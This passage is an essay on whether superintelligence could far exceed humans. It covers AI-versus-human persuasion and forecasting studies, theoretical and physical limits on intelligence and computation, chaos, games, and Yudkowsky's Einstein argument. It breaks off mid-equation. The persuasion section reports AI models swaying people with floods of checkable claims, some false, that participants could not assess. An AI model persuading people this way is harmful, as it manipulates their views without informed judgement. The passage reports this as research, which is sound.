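Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress, disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's view of superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. On forecasting, he objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected anyone for good Brier scores, so it would be strange if humans had reached the best score possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they reject this biological picture of human ability. They argue that modern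 forecasters can predict elections, as a savanna-dweller couldn't, because they have polls, training and software, and that better polls can lower even the irreducible error. They think a trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data, because forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of calculation.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that advances in AI will often improve the human side of the comparison too. That is true, but it could make the claim impossible to refute. A person who copies an AI's answers will always do as well as the AI, even in chess, where they concede that the person contributes almost nothing. The comparison is informative only if the person adds something, or if the tools are as simple as their original prediction implies.

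### Persuasion

The best test of persuasion so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

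The human persuaders had every reason to try hard. The researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants to find talented amateurs. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare for about eight hours, and offered a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All of them beat every group of humans on average, when pooled together:

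| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared individual debaters with the AI, because an average can hide a few brilliant people, and found no one whose estimated effect clearly exceeded the AI's. They then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

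The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Across the groups, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which factual richness also mattered more than model size or tailoring the message to the person.

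This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant in most areas. Persuasion was one of their two main examples of a task where AI could do little better than trained humans, yet in text conversations speed was enough for AI to beat world champions. It also supports the reply to Deutsch that a difference in speed can be decisive. But the slowed-down AI showed no sign of a deeper understanding of people, or of arguments that no human could have thought of. It was as good as an excellent debater, which is weak evidence about how persuasive an AI could become, because nobody had trained these models to be as persuasive as possible in 50 words.

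The debaters also lacked tools they might have had elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater with a well-organised file of prepared paragraphs could probably have narrowed the gap, and such a file is the sort of simple tool Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

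None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy proposal. The fourth experiment came closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children, after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. I think that's fair, because giving away a pound is very different from helping a machine to do something dangerous.

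The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants in the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared for both after about four and a half months. The prediction about self-interest has not been refuted, but mainly because nobody has tested it. The more general idea that trained humans are near the limit of persuasion looks wrong for text conversations.

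### Forecasting

AI forecasters have improved more gradually. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting competitions, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which combines several of the company's analyses, also ranks AI below the best human forecasters, though above the general public.

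In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that some of the questions concern series such as share prices and temperatures, where plentiful past data gives AI an advantage. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics, where there is much less data.

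On September 5th an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Hundreds of entrants had forecast events over about four months, including the price of oil and whether governments would restrict the building of data centres, with the most points going to those who were closest to the truth for longest. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for about $2,000, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

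This result is limited evidence. One tournament involves a lot of luck, and Preseen's bot, which came third in the spring cup, didn't make the top five in this one. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* had already compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. Humans may still have an edge on questions that take years to resolve. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, experts also think AI is still worse than the top human forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

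The contest also wasn't purely between people and machines, because many human forecasters already use AI for research. The advantage that *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes is again mostly speed. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, and Preseen's bot worked through election results in Amharic to answer a single question. This speed may be as important as good judgement, since people often rely on judgement when they don't have time to check.

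*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction may soon be falsified, but it is premature to say that it already has been. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI wouldn't *meaningfully outperform* trained humans, and they would expect a tie on ForecastBench if both were near the irreducible error. They published their defence in September 2025, before any of these results.

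We would also see a tie if AI were passing the human level on its way to something much better. There was certainly room for improvement above ordinary forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that the best human forecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. To tell whether there is similar room above the best forecasters, we would need to give AI and a strong human team the same information on the same geopolitical questions, and see whether the AI's scores keep improving after the humans' have stopped.

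## The limits that physics, mathematics and the tasks themselves set

Nobody knows how accurate the best possible election forecast would be, so testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will take more tournaments. For some simpler tasks, the best possible result is easy to work out. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player wins a round by guessing how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. A superintelligence that sees only past results couldn't do better than a child who finds this strategy. Skill can help if the coins are biased. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, a player who notices can switch to "two" and win 81% of the rounds, while one who keeps guessing "one" wins 18%.

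### The highest possible score

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is a weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards over every game of this kind, or "environment", that a computer could simulate. Each environment's weight is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its description length. They include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so an agent can't earn an unlimited score by playing one easy game forever. They measure description length in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Since no reward total exceeds 1 either, every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

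The sum favours agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low, because chess is only one environment and takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, since the learner gains a little reward in almost every environment.

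AIXI, the idealised agent with the maximum score, starts by giving each computable environment the weight $2^{-K}$. After each observation it updates these weights, as in Solomonoff induction. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because the score is the expected reward under the same starting weights, which is what AIXI maximizes. But no computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can compute $K$ in every case. Even if $K$ were computable, there would be far too many possible futures to work through.

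Hutter (2012) says in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that, at face value, this bound makes an explosion of intelligence impossible. He imagines a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play scores 1 and a program's skill climbs towards 1. Someone could also measure the same progress as $1/(1-I)$, where $I$ is the original score. A program that improved from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 would then go from 10 to 100 to 1,000, heading towards infinity, though its moves would be the same on either scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he adds that a tiny advantage near the top might still decide who survives or holds power, as fractions of a second decide races.

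The bound would matter more if humans were already close to it. Minds at the bound could differ only in speed and information, so people near it could record what a faster mind did and follow it in slow motion, much as Deutsch expects. Hutter thinks humans are unlikely to be that close. He sees no good argument that we are near the top even of what biology allows, but he admits he can't rule out that we are "already near-optimal goal achievers."

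Nobody can settle this by calculating a human's score. The ranking also depends on the weights. Legg and Hutter justify these by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, but the 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects that justification. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitably contrived programming language can bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the top. There is a ceiling whichever language they choose, but the distance between humans and the ceiling depends on that choice.

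### How much a kilogram of matter can compute

Physics gives firmer numbers, though they are for computation rather than intelligence. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If the brain used all of its 20 watts to erase bits at the minimum energy, it could erase almost $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second.

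The brain probably does much less computation than that. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation. One method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons and multiplies by the arithmetic needed to imitate each signal's effect, gave between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations (additions or multiplications) a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough to match the brain with the right software, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, the brain uses about seven million times Landauer's minimum energy per operation. A single multiplication normally involves erasing many bits, so the real inefficiency is smaller, but computation could still be much more efficient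 than it is in the brain.

Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that destroy information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer can, in principle, flip a 0 to a 1 without releasing heat, because the flip can be reversed. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation.

Speed has a limit that reversibility doesn't remove. A physical system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, and every logical operation requires such a change. Lloyd worked out the consequence for one kilogram of matter by counting its entire mass as usable energy:

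$$\frac{2mc^2}{\pi\hbar} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50} \text{ operations per second}$$

Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't increase their total speed, because each one runs more slowly. The limit is more than $10^{35}$ times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

We should not expect a practical computer to reach Lloyd's limit. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and the machine uses billions of electrons to store one bit. A one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's limit would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of about a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for sequential computation. For a more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei, the paper gives about $10^{39}$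 or $10^{40}$ operations a second. That is still $10^{24}$ times the estimate for the brain, so the limits on computing give no reason to think that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence.

### What extra computing buys in a blind search

A mind with $10^{35}$ times our computing power would hardly be better than we are at some problems.

Suppose a foundation has to decide which proposals to fund, and the proposals affect one another in such irregular ways that the only method is to evaluate every combination. Each additional proposal doubles the number of combinations. A computer that checks $10^{15}$ combinations a second can deal with 49 proposals in one second. If a computer at Lloyd's limit could check one combination per operation, which is generous, it could deal with 168. The gain from multiplying the speed by half a trillion trillion trillion is therefore

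$$\log_2\left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{50}}{10^{15}}\right) \approx 119 \text{ proposals}$$

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), Lloyd found that the universe may have performed no more than $10^{120}$ operations in its history. That would be enough for 398 proposals. A quantum computer can search an unstructured list in roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs, which doubles the number of proposals it can handle, but a foundation with a thousand would still have too many.

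### Chaos and the value of precise measurement

In prediction, too, the gain from more precise measurement is often only logarithmic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, analysed a pinball bouncing between round disks. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, because a curved surface spreads out paths that start close together. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, so an uncertainty the width of an atom has become as wide as a disk.

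If an initial error $\delta_0$ grows at a rate $\lambda$, and a prediction becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$, the prediction lasts for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If the error in a temperature forecast starts at a quarter of a degree, doubles every two days and makes the forecast useless at eight degrees, the forecast lasts five doublings, or ten days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would add about ten doublings, or 20 days. To forecast a year ahead, meteorologists would need to know the temperature everywhere to within about $10^{-54}$ of a degree, which makes no physical sense, because random molecular motion produces much larger variations.

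The real atmosphere is probably worse than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error about one cloud can spoil the forecast of that cloud within an hour, then spread to the storm around it and eventually to the weather of a continent. Finer measurements therefore buy less and less time. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz considered, whirls half as wide develop in about 63% of the time. Suppose that the first halving of the smallest feature forecasters can measure gains them five days. The next halving gains 3.15 days, and infinitely many halvings gain

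$$5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + \cdots = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

I chose the five days to illustrate the pattern, but Lorenz's own calculation also gave finite horizons of a few days for the highs and lows on a weather map and a few weeks for the largest patterns. If this theory is right, better instruments can't extend a forecast beyond its horizon unless they are perfect.

Meteorologists widely accept the theory, though *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that the original model inconsistently combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a pattern of turbulence typical of three dimensions. Snyder (2004) reported in *On the predictability of flows with many scales* that predictability seems to have an intrinsic limit in three-dimensional turbulence but not in two-dimensional turbulence. Thunderstorms are three-dimensional, but the largest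 weather systems are so wide and shallow that they behave more like two-dimensional flows.

A recent experiment suggests that the usual limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts may be too low. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. The researchers adjusted 732 starting states so that GraphCast's forecast from each one came closer to the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts were useful for up to 27.5 days, but a forecaster couldn't make these adjustments in advance, since they depend on knowing what happened. The adjusted starting states improved the forecasts of another program, Pangu-Weather, much less. This suggests that many of the adjustments corrected GraphCast's own errors, and only some corrected errors in the weather record.

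GraphCast also leaves out much of the small-scale weather that worried Lorenz. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) used a version whose grid points are one degree apart, about 110 kilometres at the equator, and restricts its conclusions to large weather systems for that reason. A model that doesn't simulate individual thunderstorms can't show how quickly an error in one would spread. The two-week estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but there's little reason to think that greater intelligence could remove the limit.

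### Planning without prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They put many long-range predictions in the hard category. Because neurons can behave chaotically, they think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable in principle, which would make it harder for a machine to control anyone precisely.

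They also say that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details aren't. For example, anyone can look up how often it rains in London in a given month, though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day of that month next year. The same distinction weakens their point about manipulation. The AIs that out-persuaded champion debaters didn't have to predict what any particular participant would think, because a message only has to work on enough people.

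Several readers answered that a capable agent would arrange not to need the predictions. One, commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, said that a machine asked for a plan would come up with one that didn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another, commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argued that control usually means staying out of situations that would require genius. Good pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper, holding it still and then aiming, so that errors have to grow again from a much smaller starting value. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

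The replies are right about most plans. A city with good drains can survive an unpredictable storm, and a general who can't predict the weather can prepare for both rain and sun. Chaos severely limits what intelligence can achieve only when success requires a detailed long-range prediction. It also makes repeated observation more valuable, which favors whoever can watch a system closely and react fast.

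### Questions that no computer can answer in general

Mathematics has limits that don't depend on measurement or speed. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had written such a program, H, they could use it to write another program, D. D takes any program's text and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H's output is "stops", D runs forever; otherwise D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong in at least this case.

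Description length is uncomputable for the same reason. Finding the shortest program that prints a given string would require running all the shorter ones, and some of these would run indefinitely without any sign of whether they would ever print it.

Turing's theorem rules out a method that works every time, but people can still settle many individual cases. The "busy beaver" game shows how hard these cases become. Mathematicians look for the machine that runs longest before it stops, among all the simplest computing machines with a given number of internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870 steps. For six states, the answer depends on a problem that resembles some of the hardest in number theory. Researchers have also described a machine with 745 states that never stops if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, but those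 axioms can't prove that it never stops.

The standard axioms of mathematics stop being enough to settle which Turing machines halt somewhere between five states and 745. Nobody knows how much of that range is beyond any mathematician, human or machine, and how much is beyond only humans. As far as anyone can tell, Turing's theorem limits people as much as machines, so it gives no reason to think machines couldn't prove far more than we do.

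### How much room there is in games

Games allow the clearest comparison between human ability and the best possible performance, because the rules are exact and the winner is obvious. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly. In draughts, or checkers, the best human player came close. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007, after almost two decades of calculation, that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, even though it has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in his last 45 years of play, and in 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

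In chess, the best programs are more than 700 rating points above Carlsen's peak. In a 2016 handicap match, the program Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, an advantage in each of four games, such as an extra pawn. It won one game and drew three. More recently, versions of the program Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, which is normally a hopeless disadvantage between strong players.

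Go programs have also become much stronger than human players. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and a successor beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0 the following year. In 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, after giving him two free stones at the start. Before these programs existed, the champions' skill looked like the product of centuries of refinement, and nobody could have told from human games alone how much better a player could get.

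A system can be far better than people on average without being near perfect, and can still have gaps that a person can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 out of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a strategy that another program had found. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while drawing its play to other parts of the board, a tactic that a human opponent would have noticed.

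In chess the top may be closer. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and the best programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers give them unbalanced openings. If a perfect player could beat today's best program in 2% of games and draw the rest, it would score 51%, which is a rating advantage of only seven points:

$$400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{0.51}{0.49}\right) \approx 7$$

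The 2% is a guess, but it illustrates how a rating scale can have an upper limit, even though that limit is hundreds of points above the best human.

The number of positions in a game is a poor guide to how much room it leaves for better play. Chess has roughly $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions and Go about $2 \times 10^{170}$, so Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player but probably not for a perfect Go player. In Nim, players take turns to remove any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 heaps of up to 1,023 objects, Nim has more than $10^{300}$ positions, but anyone who knows a rule that Charles Bouton published in 1901 can play it perfectly. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column.

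### Why structure matters more than speed

The best reply to the blind-search calculation, suggested by Bouton's rule, is that most problems people care about have structure, meaning regularities that let a solver ignore nearly all the possibilities. Few are like the foundation's thousand proposals, where every combination has to be checked separately. Finding the structure helps a solver more than any increase in speed could.

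A salesman who wants the shortest tour of 100 cities has more than $10^{155}$ tours to choose from, so many that even a computer made from the entire universe couldn't have checked them all. In 2006 a team of mathematicians nevertheless found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip, and proved that it was the shortest. They used geometry to rule out huge families of tours at once. Similarly, if each of the 100 links in a small protein could take only three shapes, the chain could fold in $3^{100}$ ways, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately because it learned regularities from around 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured.

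One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards an agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that keeps no record of its last action can't exploit this pattern, however fast it runs, but an agent that remembers that action can collect every reward. If the world contains patterns that human minds are similarly unable to exploit, a better mind could have a large advantage without much more computing power. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), a personal essay, predicts that a superintelligence would be much better than people at finding structure and choosing which variables matter, but still unable to answer every question.

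A weakness of the reply is that a problem may have no structure left to find. Some problems have almost none by design. A password of a thousand random bits has no pattern to exploit, and a computer the size of the observable universe, running since the Big Bang, could have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. A thief might still find the password written down, which is another case of choosing a plan that avoids the hard problem. Computer scientists also suspect, but haven't proved, that many practical problems, such as scheduling, have versions that no method can solve quickly. Structure in the typical case doesn't help with these versions, and a mind can't tell in advance how much structure it will find.

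Physics is an unusually favourable field because it has so much structure for a good enough mind to exploit. Einstein's field equations, for example, fit on one line and cover everything from falling apples to colliding black holes. But even when a system's equations are short, working them out from data on its behaviour can be computationally hard in the worst case.

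## The claim that a superintelligence could infer physics from a few video frames

Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple is the moral of a story about how much physics a very able civilisation could extract from a little data. In *That Alien Message* (Read the Sequences, 2008), he imagines an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers record each change as a binary digit and look for patterns.

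They work out the format first. The digits fall into groups of 32, and each group closely resembles the one before it. The first two differ in only 7 places. The message starts roughly repeating itself at the 16,385th digit, which is where the second row of a picture would begin if each row had 512 cells of 32 digits. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when the message has reached 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits.

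Researchers spend years working out the picture's geometry, and two theories remain. One is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space projected onto a flat grid. The other is that it shows a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a simple local rule. Researchers show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit data their inventors have already seen. Ten years later a second picture arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that the objects have moved slightly and that none of the leading automaton theories could have produced the change.

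Motion comes last. Two pictures give an object's velocity, and a third gives its acceleration. If the object is at $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in three pictures separated by equal times $\Delta t$, then

$$a \approx \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{\Delta t^2}$$

The third picture forces the physicists to revise their equations heavily. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as they expect.

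Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would perhaps not be favoured over Newtonian mechanics, but it would be "under direct consideration." This claim could be true even if the machine gave the theory only one chance in a thousand. He adds that the machine might guess the theory from a single frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. He thinks our own civilisation would also think of the theory, given ten years to analyse each frame.

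Since Yudkowsky decides what happens in the story, the decoders' success isn't evidence that real ones would succeed. His characters also start with thousands of years of mathematics and physics, and with brains that evolved among solid objects. He answers that mathematicians would have invented projections and calculus even in a world without falling bodies, which is plausible. But the civilisation in the story doesn't work out the deep laws of the alien universe from the pictures. Its best equations are "underspecified", and its physics is still incomplete millennia later. When the humans access the aliens' internet, they read a handful of physics papers and learn a great deal from the aliens' experiments.

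### The ideal reasoner behind the claim

Yudkowsky measures the shortfall against Solomonoff induction, which treats each possible program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. If $x$ is the string of digits seen so far, its probability is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, the sum runs over every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. The reasoner's probability that the next digit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Suppose the digits so far are 0101010101, and they fit both a 20-bit program that alternates 0 and 1 forever and a 30-bit program that prints the same ten digits and then only 1s. The first program gets 1,024 times the weight of the second because it is 10 bits shorter.

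A reasoner like this learns very quickly. If a program of $K$ bits generates the whole stream of data, that program alone keeps $M(x)$ at or above $2^{-K}$. Each time the reasoner gives less than even odds to the digit that comes next, $M$ falls by more than half, so this can happen at most $K$ times, however long the stream is. In a world with a 5,000-bit description, the ideal reasoner would make at most 5,000 such errors.

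The limit that Yudkowsky concedes, that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, follows from a short calculation. Suppose that hypotheses with a share $q$ of the probability predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0. A 1 turns up with probability $q$ and eliminates $1-q$, while a 0 turns up with probability $1-q$ and eliminates $q$. The expected loss is therefore

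$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A digit eliminates the maximum amount of probability only when the reasoner considers its possible values equally likely. If the reasoner is already 99% sure of the next digit, seeing it eliminates only about 2% of the probability on average, which is why the later pictures in the story add so little information.

An image seems to contain more than enough information under this limit. One uncompressed webcam frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up about 22 million bits, and ordinary compression might reduce it to a million. Yudkowsky's defenders on LessWrong have guessed that a program for general relativity would need only a few thousand bits, so even the compressed frame would have hundreds of times as many bits as the program.

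The comparison shows that the quantity of data needn't be an obstacle, but not that the data contain the relevant information. A photograph of a sealed envelope can contain ten million bits without any information about the letter inside, and most of what remains in a compressed image of an apple is texture and electronic noise.

No machine could find the law by trying every program, either. On Lloyd's estimate, even the whole universe couldn't have run through all the 400-bit programs, let alone those of several thousand bits. A real superintelligence would need a way to go almost directly to the right hypothesis, as Einstein seems to have done.

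### How Einstein found the theory

Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that Einstein had almost no experimental data to guide him towards general relativity except the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which he used only at the end. He says Einstein looked at the other laws of physics, worked out what kind of law nature seems to follow, and predicted the next one.

The history supports much of this. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity made the speed of light the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. Newton's gravity didn't fit this theory because it acts instantly over any distance. In 1907, while working at the patent office in Bern, Einstein realised that someone falling freely wouldn't feel their own weight. Under the equivalence principle, nobody inside a small closed box can tell whether the box is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space.

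Einstein's theory of gravity relies on the mass that resists acceleration being equal to the mass that gravity pulls on, which physicists had already tested. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), which uses Einstein's case to argue that language models can't make such discoveries, reports that Newton had confirmed this to one part in a thousand with pendulums, and that Loránd Eötvös had reached one part in a billion. Einstein had very little data that contradicted Newton, but he had extremely precise evidence that the two masses are equal.

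By 1912 Einstein had decided that gravity must be a curvature of spacetime, but he didn't know the mathematics of curved spaces. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, pointed him to the geometry that Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854. They wrote down equations very close to the final ones, then rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations couldn't reproduce Newton's theory when gravity is weak. In 1913 they published a different, incorrect set.

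Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated what the 1913 equations implied for Mercury. They got an extra rotation of 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43. Einstein still defended the theory for two more years. When he abandoned it in the autumn of 1915, he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that his reasons included its wrong result for Mercury and its failure to treat rotation properly. He went back to the approach of 1912 and presented four papers to the Prussian Academy in November. On the 18th he showed that his new theory accounted for Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds, and on the 25th he presented the field equations in their final form.

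So Mercury was a late check, but it had also helped to show Einstein that he was on the wrong track. Yudkowsky's statement that Einstein made no mistake that needed further experimental evidence to correct is true only in the narrow sense that the evidence that corrected him already existed. Einstein was also lucky that an early test of his theory failed. In 1914 German astronomers travelled to Crimea to photograph a solar eclipse and measure how much the Sun bends starlight, but war broke out and Russia interned them. Einstein's prediction was then half the correct value, so good photographs would have contradicted him.

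Historians disagree about what guided Einstein to general relativity. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, describes a young Einstein who was hostile to finding laws by looking for the simplest mathematics. Norton says Einstein came to believe in this method when he realised that neglecting it had delayed general relativity by three years and nearly lost him priority. Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein’s 1915 discovery of general relativity*, calls it a myth that beautiful mathematics led Einstein to the theory, and credits physical insights that came from demanding a coherent account of nature.

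If Norton is right, a mind with more faith in simple equations might have completed general relativity in 1912, which supports Yudkowsky's claim. Smolin's account supports it less, because Einstein's physical insights came from thinking about light, electricity and moving observers as well as falling bodies. The two accounts are compatible, because Einstein could have needed physical insight to reach the right family of theories and simplicity to choose among them.

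Yudkowsky also imagines other Earths on which nobody took Einstein's route. Physicists there patch Newton's theory with one unexplained correction after another, for Mercury, starlight and clocks in aeroplanes, until somebody finds the simple equations behind them all. People on such an Earth would insist that not even a perfect reasoner could have guessed the theory from Mercury alone. The example is a good warning against assuming that anyone would need as much data as people used. But Yudkowsky also warns that people remember whoever reached the truth first, often by reasoning from the least evidence, which makes armchair reasoning look more reliable than it is.

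### Theorems that leave few rivals

Two later results explain how so little data could have been enough. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock examined what could go on the left-hand side of an equation that sets the geometry of spacetime equal to its matter and energy. He required an expression built only from the metric (the quantity $g_{\mu\nu}$, which gives distances and times in spacetime) and its first and second derivatives. The expression also had to respect the local conservation of energy and momentum. In four dimensions, he proved, the only possibility is

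$$a\left(R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}R\,g_{\mu\nu}\right) + b\,g_{\mu\nu}$$

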